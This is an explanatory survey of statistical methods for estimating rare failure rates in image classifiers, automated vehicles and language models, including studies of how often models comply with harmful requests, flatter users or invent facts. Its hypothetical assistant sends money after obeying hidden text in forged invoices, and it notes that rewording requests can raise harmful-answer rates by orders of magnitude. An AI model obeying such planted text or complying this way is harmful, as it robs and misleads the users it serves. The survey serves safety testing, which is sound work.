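Multilevel splitting requires a score that shows how close each input came to causing a failure, but it doesn't need weaker agents or a predictor. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied it to image classifiers and other networks. For a classifier, the score can be the network's output for the strongest wrong answer minus its output for the right one, so a score of zero or more counts as a failure.

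The tester draws 10,000 inputs from P, sorts them by score and keeps the top tenth. The lowest score among these becomes the first level, which about one input in ten from P reaches. The tester copies the kept inputs until there are 10,000 again and moves each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. The rule for these steps keeps the copies distributed like draws from P that reached the level. The top tenth of the new batch sets the second level, which about one input in a hundred from P reaches. The process continues until the level reaches zero. The failure probability is the product of the fractions of each batch that reach the next level, so a one-in-a-billion failure takes about nine rounds.

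Splitting does not work with a pass-or-fail outcome, because all the inputs that pass have the same score. There is no top tenth to keep and no way to tell which changes bring an input closer to failure. The score also has to rise as inputs get closer to failing. If a failing input's neighbours all look perfectly safe, it is as hard to find by splitting as by random sampling.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that decides whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had set 500 safety conditions for it, and formal verification, which proves properties mathematically, had shown that 172 of them can be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, in about 3 seconds for a typical condition. Ten billion random samples took about 3 minutes per condition and missed 8 of the rarest violations. The two methods gave matching probabilities for the more common violations.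 Splitting also agreed with random sampling on a much larger image classifier with about 2 million parameters, wherever random sampling could produce an answer.

The result is again an estimate. It would be right on average if the small steps sampled each level perfectly, but they do so only approximately. Webb and colleagues also found that keeping too large a fraction in each round introduced errors. If an input can never fail, the levels would keep approaching zero forever, so the program stops once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and reports a probability of zero. A violation found this way proves that the network can fail, but a reported zero does not prove that it can't, and it is not an upper bound with a stated confidence.

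A rising threshold also helps when disturbances arrive throughout an episode, not only at its start. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) train a sampler that chooses each disturbance according to the current state. They first count the worst fraction of episodes as failures, then raise the threshold until only real failures count. They demonstrate the method on a controller that balances a pendulum, and it produces a weighted estimate. Moss and colleagues fitted a surrogate model to the runway detector described earlier instead of using a threshold method, because the detector returns only a detection or a miss. By 2023 they were using their estimates to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US aviation authority.

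### Cars in simulated traffic

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce automated vehicle testing, describes importance sampling as common in studies of scenario-based tests. The largest saving comes from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023).

Their sampler controls the other cars on the road. P is a traffic model, built from recordings of human drivers, that gives the probability of each manoeuvre in each situation. Under Q, nearly all cars follow P nearly all the time, but at a critical moment the car that poses the greatest danger makes an adversarial move, such as cutting in, with a probability that a neural network has learned.

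An episode's weight is the product, over all its moments, of each manoeuvre's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. This ratio is 1 wherever the sampler doesn't change the traffic. That avoids much of the problem with weighting long texts, where small errors at every word multiply into a huge one. It also means the tester knows every weight exactly, as long as the traffic model is accepted as P.

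Training such a sampler is difficult because most moments of driving have nothing to do with crashes. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together so that the network could learn from them. In a highway test, this removed over 99% of the time steps.

Testing effort was measured as the number of tests needed to estimate the crash probability to within 30% of its true value, with 90% confidence. Plain sampling reaches that precision after about 30 crashes.

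| Setting | Plain sampling | Oversampled traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

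In the first setting, crashes were about 20,000 times as common as in normal traffic, but the amount of testing needed fell only about 2,000-fold because a few heavily weighted crashes contributed much of the uncertainty. Feng and colleagues compared the estimate with 234 million episodes run without oversampling, and the rates of each type of crash agreed within the precision of the test. The comparison also showed that an alternative way of training the sampler gave too low a crash rate.

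The real car drove around an empty track while the test system fed it simulated vehicles. Nobody could drive 25 million plain tests to check these two results. A precision of 30% after 156 tests also implies that at least one test in six ended in a crash, so the estimate is based on a few dozen crashes, produced by a sampler that favored conditions likely to cause them.

All five results are unbiased estimates, meaning they are correct on average over many repetitions. Their margins of error come from the spread of the crashes that occurred. They do not give a guaranteed upper bound, partly because the sampler can make some crashes rarer. If it makes an adversarial move with probability one half at each of ten critical moments, a crash that requires ordinary behaviour at all ten occurs about a thousand times less often than in normal traffic. The sampler also varies only the behaviour of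 traffic on given roads, so the estimates leave out crashes with other causes, such as weather.

### Results from 2026

The same research group has since turned the method into a proposed safety test that an independent body could run. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for estimating an overall crash rate partly on the finding that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test made up only of unusual emergencies would miss most of these crashes.

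Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They first checked the traffic model, in which simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's accident records. The driving system then drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with oversampled dangers. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate. The laps also showed that the car could get stuck in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular position. The developers fixed the fault after hearing of it.

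This test is more complete than the one in 2023, but it is weak evidence that oversampling saves testing, because a system that crashes every 330 miles produces 30 crashes in only about 10,000 miles of plain simulated driving. Oversampling becomes necessary for a system near the human crash rate, where 30 crashes take 10 million miles. The figure is an unbiased estimate of the crash rate in the simulator, again without a guaranteed limit. The test also gave the software the exact positions of all other road users, so it doesn't account for errors in what the car's sensors detect.

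Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) study errors of that kind in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested a commercial system for driverless trucks in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in ahead, and added noise to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 episodes of random noise. A simple driver model like those used in earlier studies crashed in 40% of such episodes, so failures were much easier to find in those studies.

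Warner and colleagues tried two searches of 300 episodes each. Adaptive stress testing, which trains an adversary to cause likely collisions, produced a crash in 94.6% of episodes. Nearly all the crashes followed a similar pattern, with noise far less probable than in the random episodes. The other search trained a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far. It produced only nine crashes, but these were more varied, and their noise was about as probable as in the random episodes. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision.

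Because these are searches, they neither estimate nor bound the failure probability. The only bound comes from the 2,000 random episodes. By the rule of three, the truck crashes in at most 0.15% of episodes in this one scenario with this noise. The noise model describes the worst sensor the specification allows, so Warner and colleagues argue that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe.

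### What a guaranteed limit would take

To turn these weighted estimates into upper bounds, the testers would need a margin that is valid for any number of tests, like the Bernstein-type one described earlier. The usual margins assume that the average is approximately normally distributed, which is true with enough tests but may be badly wrong when a few heavy weights dominate.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) replaces that assumption with an empirical Bernstein bound, whose margin is calculated from the observed variance. The method is meant to certify sets of starting states from which a controlled system stays safe. Such a bound generally also needs a known limit on the largest weight. The traffic sampler would therefore need a limit on how much it reduces the probability of ordinary manoeuvres.

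*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same separation for ordinary software. The tester may use any sampler, but must attach a certificate to its estimate that is valid no matter when the test stops. The resulting limit is correct even with a poor sampler, though a better sampler gives a tighter limit for the same number of tests.

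## How much testing has it saved for language models?

The traffic tests could weight each crash exactly because a written model gave the probability of every manoeuvre. A language model gives such probabilities for its own answers, since it draws each token from a distribution it computes, but not for the messages people send it. Researchers have therefore split the problem in two, although the failure probability μ depends on both parts. Some study input rarity, the chance that a random input makes the model fail when its answer to each input is fixed. Others study output rarity, the chance f(x) that a fixed prompt x leads to a failure when the model draws its answer at random.

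The difference matters most when someone is trying to cause the failure. Suppose two versions of the assistant both have a μ of 1 in 100 million. The first sends money whenever a message contains one particular phrase, which occurs in 1 of 100 million requests. The second has a 1 in 100 million chance of sending money on every request. In ordinary use, they lose money equally often. But an attacker who discovers the phrase can rob every user of the first version, and would need about 100 million attempts per theft against the second. In an intermediate case, where a forged invoice works once in 10,000 times, an attacker who sends 10,000 copies has a 63% chance of at least one theft.

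### Random inputs and a fixed answer

Work on rare inputs in language models starts from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton tested three small models, with one, two and four layers. Each model always gave its highest-scoring next token, so the same input always led to the same output. As a harmless stand-in for failure, they used the model producing one particular target token as its next token.

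Wu and Hilton defined eight simple input distributions instead of trying to model real messages. Each distribution draws every token independently, so an input's exact probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. One produces hexadecimal characters, another produces English words in random order, and another produces "He screamed" or "She screamed" followed by capital letters and punctuation. For each model and distribution, they ran the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to obtain reference probabilities, then picked 256 target output tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method had only 65,536 runs of the model per target, so few that plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

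Two of the methods are importance samplers. The first keeps the tokens independent but raises the probability of those that increase the target's score, and repeats this adjustment as it draws more samples. It misses the effects of token combinations, such as when a target scores highly only if the last two tokens match. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, and more often visits inputs that give the target a high score. Both weight each success by P(x)/Q(x).

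A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), estimates the probability without searching for inputs that produce the target. It runs the model on random inputs and records its activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its final scores. It splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns n real records into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion, as many as the reference run used. The estimate is the fraction of these artificial records that would make the model output the target. It is valid only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

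Both importance samplers beat QLD. QLD beat a simple bell-curve fit, which was barely better than giving the same guess for every target. The first sampler did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Wu and Hilton finalized their methods using four of the recipes before trying the other four, and the results were similar for both sets of four.

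The language model papers report accuracy scores rather than the number of tests saved. For comparison, plain sampling needs 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 event at least once, and 3 billion runs for a one-in-a-billion event.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods like QLD despite the result, because an importance sampler has to find failures before it can count them. They give the example of a hash function, where nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Treating the outputs as random still gives an estimate of that output's probability, but an importance sampler would estimate zero because it would not find such an input.

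This work provides little evidence about attacks on the assistant, because it treats inputs as strings of independent tokens and failures as single tokens, which a developer could simply filter out. Forged invoices and thefts do not fit these assumptions. Wu and Hilton acknowledge both limits and suggest using a second model to generate realistic inputs. The weights would then depend on how closely that model matches real messages.

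### How the scoring changes the winner

Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. Their methods often produced zeros, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. Fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which a tester does not have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison in July 2026 with a rule that needs no such adjustment. If μ is the true probability and m the estimate, the loss is

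∫ from μ to m of (t − μ) / (t + d)^h dt.

The small constant d keeps the loss finite when m is zero, and the exponent h sets how much more the loss penalizes low estimates than high ones. Setting h = 2 and d = 0 gives Wu and Hilton's rule. The loss is then 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. For errors of a factor of 100, the losses are 3.6 and 94. With h = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor have about the same loss.

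Parulekar and Liu also added a new estimator that applies multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues used on image classifiers, to a language model's activations instead of its inputs. Splitting takes small random steps, which are easy with continuous values such as activations but hard with text. The estimator fits a probability distribution to activations recorded from random inputs. The score for each level is the target token's lead over the strongest other token.

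When the penalties for underestimates and overestimates were roughly equal, the new estimator beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, QLD beat it because QLD tends to overestimate. The two importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest targets, so their win in 2024 depended partly on a correction that nobody could apply to a new system.

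QLD tended to overestimate on three small models, but that doesn't guarantee its next estimate will be too high, so a safety test can't rely on it to err on the high side. Parulekar and Liu call their own estimator "not a formal safety-certification method". Its fitted distribution can be wrong in the tail, and some of the activations it counts may not correspond to any text.

A target with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its reference value has a relative standard error of about 48%. That is small compared with the methods' errors, which can reach several orders of magnitude, but it limits how finely the methods can be ranked on the rarest targets.

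### One prompt and random answers

For output rarity, P is the tested model's own distribution over answers to one prompt, and any tester who can run the model can compute it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows why testing one answer per prompt is not enough. The study tested five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests, with no jailbreak (wording designed to defeat a model's safety training). Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

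To estimate these small probabilities with fewer answers, the tester builds a second model that produces the failure more often. The study uses an altered copy of the tested model that refuses less readily. The tester draws answers from the copy, has a judge mark the harmful ones, and counts each of those at its importance weight. For an answer with tokens y₁ to y_L, this weight is

w(y) = [p(y₁)/q(y₁)] · [p(y₂)/q(y₂)] · … · [p(y_L)/q(y_L)],

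where p and q are the probabilities that the original and the copy give each token, based on the prompt and the tokens before it.

The product becomes unstable over long answers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two models' probabilities differ by a factor of 1.1 at each token, with the direction varying independently so that the weights average one. After 500 tokens, the weights vary so much that 90 answers provide about as much information as one answer would if all weights were equal. With a factor of 1.2, matching that takes about 13 million answers. The estimate then depends mostly on a few heavily weighted answers, and most runs contain none of them.

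Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that show what a good second model must do. If a share r of its answers are failures, the variance of an estimate from N answers is

(μ²/N) · [ (1−r)/r + D/r ],

where μ here means the failure probability for the one prompt. D measures how far the second model's mix of failures departs from the original's, and is zero when it raises the probability of every failing answer by the same factor. Suppose half of the second model's answers are failures. With D = 0, 100 answers give a standard error of 10%. With D = 99, the same precision takes about 20,000. A copy that has learned one way to fail and repeats it can have a high r and still give a poor estimate.

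*Estimating Tail Risks* controls the weights in two ways. It mixes some of the original model's probabilities into the copy's at every token, so that every answer the original could give remains possible. It can also have the copy write only the beginning of an answer and the original write the rest, which leaves fewer ratios in the product. The study uses a tenth of the requests to find the setting that should give the least variable estimates, then applies that setting to all of them.

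### A saving of 10 to 20 times

The resulting estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain answers but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 plain answers would have had only a 5% chance of including any failures. The study also estimated how often two models flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 leading questions for each. Estimates from the altered copies were at least as accurate as those from plain sampling at every sample size tried, and the improvement was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

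The reference values are the weak point of the comparison. They come from plain sampling with 10,000 answers per request, so a reference of 1 in 10,000 rests on a single failure. Its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000, a factor of more than 200. The comparison also leaves out every request for which the plain answers contained no failure, about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and over 80% for Olmo-3-7B. Some of the study's estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no reference run of this size could confirm.

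If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone can produce a measured failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Using fewer samples does not reduce this error, because the second model estimates how often the judge flags an answer, whether or not the judge is right.

In the same study, another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An attacker can reword a request as well as repeat it, so a low f(x) for the tester's wording gives little protection.

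### A larger saving on events that can be checked

Yang and colleagues gave up realism so that they could test rarer events with reliable reference values. In most of their tests, the event is that a chosen token appears anywhere in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. A tester can estimate the probability of this event from ordinary outputs, even if the token never appears in them. For each output, the tester adds up the model's probabilities that the token comes next, up to and including the position where it first appears, or to the end if it doesn't. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability of the event, so the tester averages it over many outputs. Each output contributes to the estimate for every token in the vocabulary, including those that almost never occur. For the rarest events, this method gave relative standard errors of about 1%. For an event with a probability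 of one in a billion, counting appearances would have taken around 100 billion outputs to reach even 10%.

Their second model is also a modified copy of the original, but they train it step by step to produce the event. The training needs no examples of the event, only a score that rises as the event becomes more likely. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the program increases the penalty when the weights begin to vary too much. Each copy trains on 38,400 outputs before the estimation begins.

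Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and on a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. They counted how many outputs a method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling meets this standard after about 3/μ outputs. This is the rule of three again, because at that point its only likely error is to see no event at all, which happens 5% of the time. The results for GPT-2 Small include these:

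| Event | Probability | Outputs, plain sampling | Outputs, second model | Saving in outputs | Saving in computing, training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 10 | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 87 million | 349 | 250,000 times | 1,750 times |
| One token within 50 | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 84,000 times | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order, rarest case | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
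| Three tokens in any order, rarest case | 3.7 in a million | 800,000 | 4,096 | 196 times | 11 times |
| Three tokens in order, commonest case | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 12 times | none (59 times more) |

The first two rows give averages over ten events each. For events of that rarity, the average saving was more than 800-fold, including training, at all three lengths and every level of accuracy shown. On the larger model, the second model needed about 1,400 ten-token outputs, while plain sampling needed 135 million. In another set of tests, where the event was a simple classifier rating the output as profane, the method reduced the number of outputs needed in 44 of 47 cases.

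The contrast with the 10 to 20 times in *Estimating Tail Risks* comes largely from how rare the events are. The number of outputs plain sampling needs grows in proportion to 1/μ, while the number needed with a good second model hardly changes. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, plain sampling needs about 30,000 outputs to meet the factor-of-ten standard, so even a perfect method could not save much once training is counted. In the tests with three tokens in order, training saved more than it used only once the probability fell to somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000.

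The saving also shrank as the events became more complicated. Three tokens in any order can appear in six sequences, and the second model has to keep producing all of them in roughly the right proportions. A theft by the assistant can happen in far more ways. Theft also has no obvious score to train on, whereas a chosen token can be scored by the model's own probability for it. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a step that the failure requires. For the assistant, this could be issuing any payment command, since every theft includes one. In their preliminary experiments, the method still worked when the score was broader than the event, but its errors grew with the mismatch.

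Accuracy within a factor of ten in 95% of runs is also a loose standard for a safety claim. In the remaining runs, the estimate can be far too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that steady weights among the observed failures do not show that the second model has found the other failures.

### Sampling without a second model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) avoids the unstable ratios by generating all text with the original model and choosing which unfinished answers to continue.

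Suppose the tester starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and pauses after 20 tokens. Based on the model's internal activations, the tester judges that 10 of them may turn harmful. The tester copies these until there are 500 and thins out the other 990 to 500. The 500 copies share the 10 answers' original total weight of 10/1,000, so each has a weight of 1/50,000. The model then continues all 1,000 answers, and the tester repeats the procedure at later pauses. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers.

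This estimate is right on average however the tester forms the groups, because the total weight of each group never changes. Bad grouping only makes it more variable. If a harmful answer develops from a beginning that looked harmless, its weight is about 1 in 500, a hundred times that of a promising copy. The tester can also reuse the finished answers if the definition of failure changes, whereas a second model built for the old definition may rarely produce the new kind of failure.

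Liu and colleagues report that their method is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models. Their theory gives the approximate spread of the estimate when the number of answers is large, but not an upper limit for a run in which no answer is harmful.

### From a sample of prompts to a whole deployment

Even a perfect estimate of f(x) for one prompt doesn't show how the model will behave on a billion others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this by extrapolating instead of oversampling. They measure how likely the model is to show a behaviour on each prompt in a modest sample. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to forecast how likely the behaviour is on the worst prompt in a much larger set.

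Suppose, as a simplified example, that the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing harmful advice, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If this chance keeps growing tenfold with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of a million prompts will produce harmful advice about one time in 10. A developer could therefore predict from 1,000 prompts that a problem will appear after release, even though no answer in the test was harmful.

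The forecast assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the sample, and that the trend among the riskiest sampled prompts continues to rarer, riskier ones. Attacks can break the second assumption even when the first holds. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack that nearly always works, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. A curve fitted to the other requests will then underestimate the risk.

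Jones and colleagues also needed the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt, which takes many samples to measure. According to *Estimating Tail Risks*, they instead used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, written in advance. A model can give harmful advice in many other words, so this figure can be far below the probability that it gives any harmful answer. Estimates from an altered copy of the model could replace the fixed answer's probability.

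*Estimating Tail Risks* tried a simpler forecast with its own estimates. If a share F of prompts have a failure probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F at 99%, this is 95% for 300 prompts. The study used 30% of its 7,725 reworded requests to estimate F and reliably predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. This was a mild test because the split was random, rewordings of the same request probably fell on both sides, and the forecast covered only about twice as many prompts as the sample. Without a fitted curve, the formula gives a zero chance of exceeding the highest value in the sample, however large n is.

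### Why there is still no limit for an assistant in use

None of these studies provides a guaranteed upper bound on the failure probability of a frontier model under real traffic. The first obstacle is that an output sampler does not help find rare inputs. Suppose the assistant's maker draws a million requests from its log and measures f(x) for each without error, and the highest value is 1 in a billion. By the rule of three, up to 3 in a million of all requests could still have a higher failure probability, and the assistant might fail on every one. The upper bound on μ is therefore about 3 in a million, the same as after a million plain tests without a failure.

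To do better, the maker would have to oversample dangerous inputs as well and multiply the input weight by the output weight. *Estimating Tail Risks* mentions combining its method with estimates over inputs, such as Wu and Hilton's. To calculate the input weights, the maker would again need the probabilities of real messages, or a log of them large enough to filter.

The second obstacle is that k is not known for the outputs. A guaranteed limit needs a minimum for q(y)/p(y) over all failing answers, including those that the second model never produced. Mixing the original model into the second model at every token gives a minimum that is too small to be useful. If half of each token's probability comes from the original, the ratio for a 100-token answer is at least 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Drawing half of the answers entirely from the original, like mixing a guess with ordinary traffic,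 guarantees only a k of one half, so the limit would be twice as high as with plain sampling. All of the reported saving depends on the second models raising the probability of every important failure, and the tests measure this only for failures that somebody has found.

The altered copies in *Estimating Tail Risks* and the training in Yang and colleagues' method also require the tested model's weights. The model's developer has these, but an outside evaluator usually does not.

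The assistant reads a mailbox, calls tools and may exchange several messages with its user before it pays a bill. *Estimating Tail Risks* gives a formula for such conversations that multiplies the weights of all the assistant's turns, with a second model simulating the user, but its experiments cover only single answers from models that do not write out their reasoning first. The weight for a conversation with 20 assistant turns of 500 tokens each would be a product of 10,000 ratios. The estimate would also depend on how closely the simulated user resembles the people, including attackers, who write to the real assistant.

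## What happens when the sampler misses some of the failures?

The savings in the tests on cars and language models depend on the sampler reaching every important kind of failure. A sampler that misses one kind still produces an estimate, and no one can tell from the estimate that anything is missing.

Suppose an assistant wrongly sends money to strangers when it obeys hidden text in some invoices, which happens once in 100 million requests, and when it obeys some genuine charity newsletters that ask the reader to donate, which happens once in a million. The tester's sampler draws the failing invoices 10,000 times as often as they occur in use, but it never draws a newsletter, because nobody wrote one as an attack. A million draws then produce about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The weighted average is about 1 in 100 million, with a standard error of 10%. Ten million draws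 reduce that error to 3%, but the estimate still leaves out the newsletters. The true failure probability is 101 times the estimate, so a billion requests would lead to about 1,010 wrongful payments, when the tester expects 10.

The zero-failure bound goes wrong in the same way. If the maker retrains the assistant to ignore hidden text and then runs 30,000 clean tests, the formula gives a limit of 1 in 100 million, although the newsletters still cause a wrongful payment once in a million requests. The proof works only for inputs that the sampler draws at least k times as often as they occur in deployment. Let u be the probability, under P, of a failure on any other input. The tests limit only the rest of μ, so at confidence 1−δ the correct bound is

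μ ≤ ln(1/δ) / (kN) + u.

More draws from Q reduce the first term and leave u unchanged. Raising the number of tests without a failure from 30,000 to 30 million lowers the bound from 1.01 to 1.00001 in a million.

The same formula applies when the sampler draws some failing inputs too rarely rather than never. If newsletters appear in the tests at a hundredth of their usual frequency, setting k to 0.01 makes u zero, but the limit from 30,000 clean tests is then a loose 1 in 100. If k is 10,000, the newsletters count toward u again. The tester does not know u, and before further testing knows only that it is at most the share of deployment inputs that the sampler neglects and that might cause a failure. If these inputs are the newsletters with donation appeals and make up 1 in 10,000 requests, u is at most 1 in 10,000.

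### Why the usual checks do not reveal it

A second assistant that ignores donation appeals but is otherwise identical to the first would produce the same transcripts on the same million draws from Q. Every statistic that a tester calculates from the transcripts would therefore be the same too. The sample variance, for example, measures how much the observed weights differ from one another, so it doesn't account for newsletters that the tester never drew.

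Testers also use the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It falls when a few draws with large weights dominate an estimate. In the example, all 100 failures have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 100, the maximum. Testers can also check the average weight of all draws, including the harmless ones, which should be close to one if the sampler can produce everything that occurs in deployment. A sampler designed to skip harmless requests is expected to fail this check, and the average does not show whether the skipped requests really are harmless.

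A sampler can miss failures even if it gives every input a positive probability, so that its estimate is right on average. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves this with an example in which the input X is a single number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The system fails if X is at least γ or at most −cγ, where c is between 0 and 3. The tester knows only about the failures on the right and draws from a normal distribution centred on γ. As γ grows and failures become rarer, the true variance of the estimate, relative to μ², grows exponentially. But if the number of draws grows only as a power of γ, the estimate almost always ends up near the probability of the right-hand failures alone. The relative variance that the tester calculates from the draws grows only polynomially, so the estimate looks efficient.

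With γ = 5 and c = 0.9, the right-hand failures have a probability of 2.9 in 10 million and the left-hand ones 3.4 in a million. Ten thousand draws from the shifted curve give about 5,000 failures and an estimate near 2.9 in 10 million, with a standard error of about 2.4%. The true μ is 13 times larger than this estimate. A draw lands among the left-hand failures about once in 10²¹ attempts, and its weight is then at least 1.6 × 10¹⁵. One such draw in this test would raise the estimated probability above 100 billion. The estimate is right on average only because of these draws, which no tester will ever see. Its true variance is about 10¹⁶ times that of plain sampling.

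For c between 1 and 3, the left-hand failures add an amount to the relative variance that grows roughly like exp(γ²·(2 − (c−1)²/2)). The limit on c is 3 because the exponent is positive only below that value. When c is larger, the left-hand failures are so improbable that they contribute little to the variance, even with their enormous weights.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe the general case in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*. Each separate failure region has a dominating point, which for bell-curve inputs is the most probable input in that region. If two regions lie about equally far from the centre and the sampler is centred on only one dominating point, an occasional draw that lands in the other region gets an enormous weight. A safe sampler mixes bell curves, one centred on each dominating point, which requires finding them all.

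Common adaptive methods can miss a dominating point. Arief, Huang and colleagues tried several on a two-dimensional problem with two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method starts with a milder definition of failure, fits a sampler to the inputs that meet it, and then tightens the definition step by step. With a single bell curve as the sampler, it found only one of the two points and underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, while reporting a relative error below 5% in most settings. Multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues used on image classifiers, underestimated it by 30% to 40%. The cross-entropy method did well when it could fit two bell curves, but a tester would have to know beforehand that two were enough.

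### Mixing in ordinary draws

Mixing in ordinary traffic, suggested earlier as protection against an unreliable guess, also helps here. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. A share λ of the tests comes from P and the rest from Q, so every input appears at least λ times as often as in deployment. No weight then exceeds 1/λ, and the variance is at most 1/λ times that of plain sampling. In the bell-curve example, setting λ to one half reduces the variance from 10¹⁶ times that of plain sampling to at most twice.

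With enough draws, the mixture also lets the tester notice the omission. In six million tests of the assistant with λ at one half, three million requests come from ordinary traffic, and there is a 95% chance that at least one of them is a newsletter that triggers a payment. One such failure has a weight of 2, compared with about 1/5,000 for a failing invoice, so it alone raises the estimate from 1 in 100 million to about 34 in 100 million.

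For failures that the sampler misses, however, the guaranteed factor is only λ. A clean run of N tests therefore limits u to about 3/(λN) at 95% confidence, which is what the λN ordinary draws would have shown alone. In each row of this table, 30,000 clean tests come from a sampler with k = 10,000, so the limit on the failures it covers is always about 1 in 100 million:

| Share λ of ordinary draws | Total tests | Limit on missed failures |
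|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33,000 | 9 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 60,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 99.99% | 300 million | 1 in 100 million |

To bound the probability of the missed failures as tightly as that of the covered ones, the tester must run the 300 million ordinary tests that oversampling was meant to avoid. A defensive mixture keeps a bad sampler from doing much worse than plain sampling, but it cannot improve on plain sampling for failures the sampler doesn't reach.

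### Counting every unproven input as a failure

Arief, Huang and colleagues propose a different method, Deep-PrAE, which marks out the inputs it can prove are safe and treats all others as failures. The probability of those other inputs is then an upper limit on μ, even if the sampler missed some of the failures among them.

Proving that untested inputs are safe requires an assumption about the system, in this case orthogonal monotonicity. Each input is a list of non-negative numbers, such as how hard the car ahead brakes at successive moments. The assumption is that if the system fails on one input, it also fails on every input whose numbers are all at least as large. So if the system passes a test, it would also pass on every input whose numbers are all no larger. In two dimensions, each passed test proves that a rectangle of inputs is safe, with one corner at zero and the opposite corner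 at the tested input.

The method has two stages:

1. The tester runs the system on inputs from any sampler, preferably one that produces many failures and near misses, and records which inputs pass.
2. The tester trains a neural network to separate passing from failing inputs, then makes it stricter until everything it labels safe lies inside the proven rectangles. Importance sampling then gives the probability, under P, of everything that the network does not label safe.

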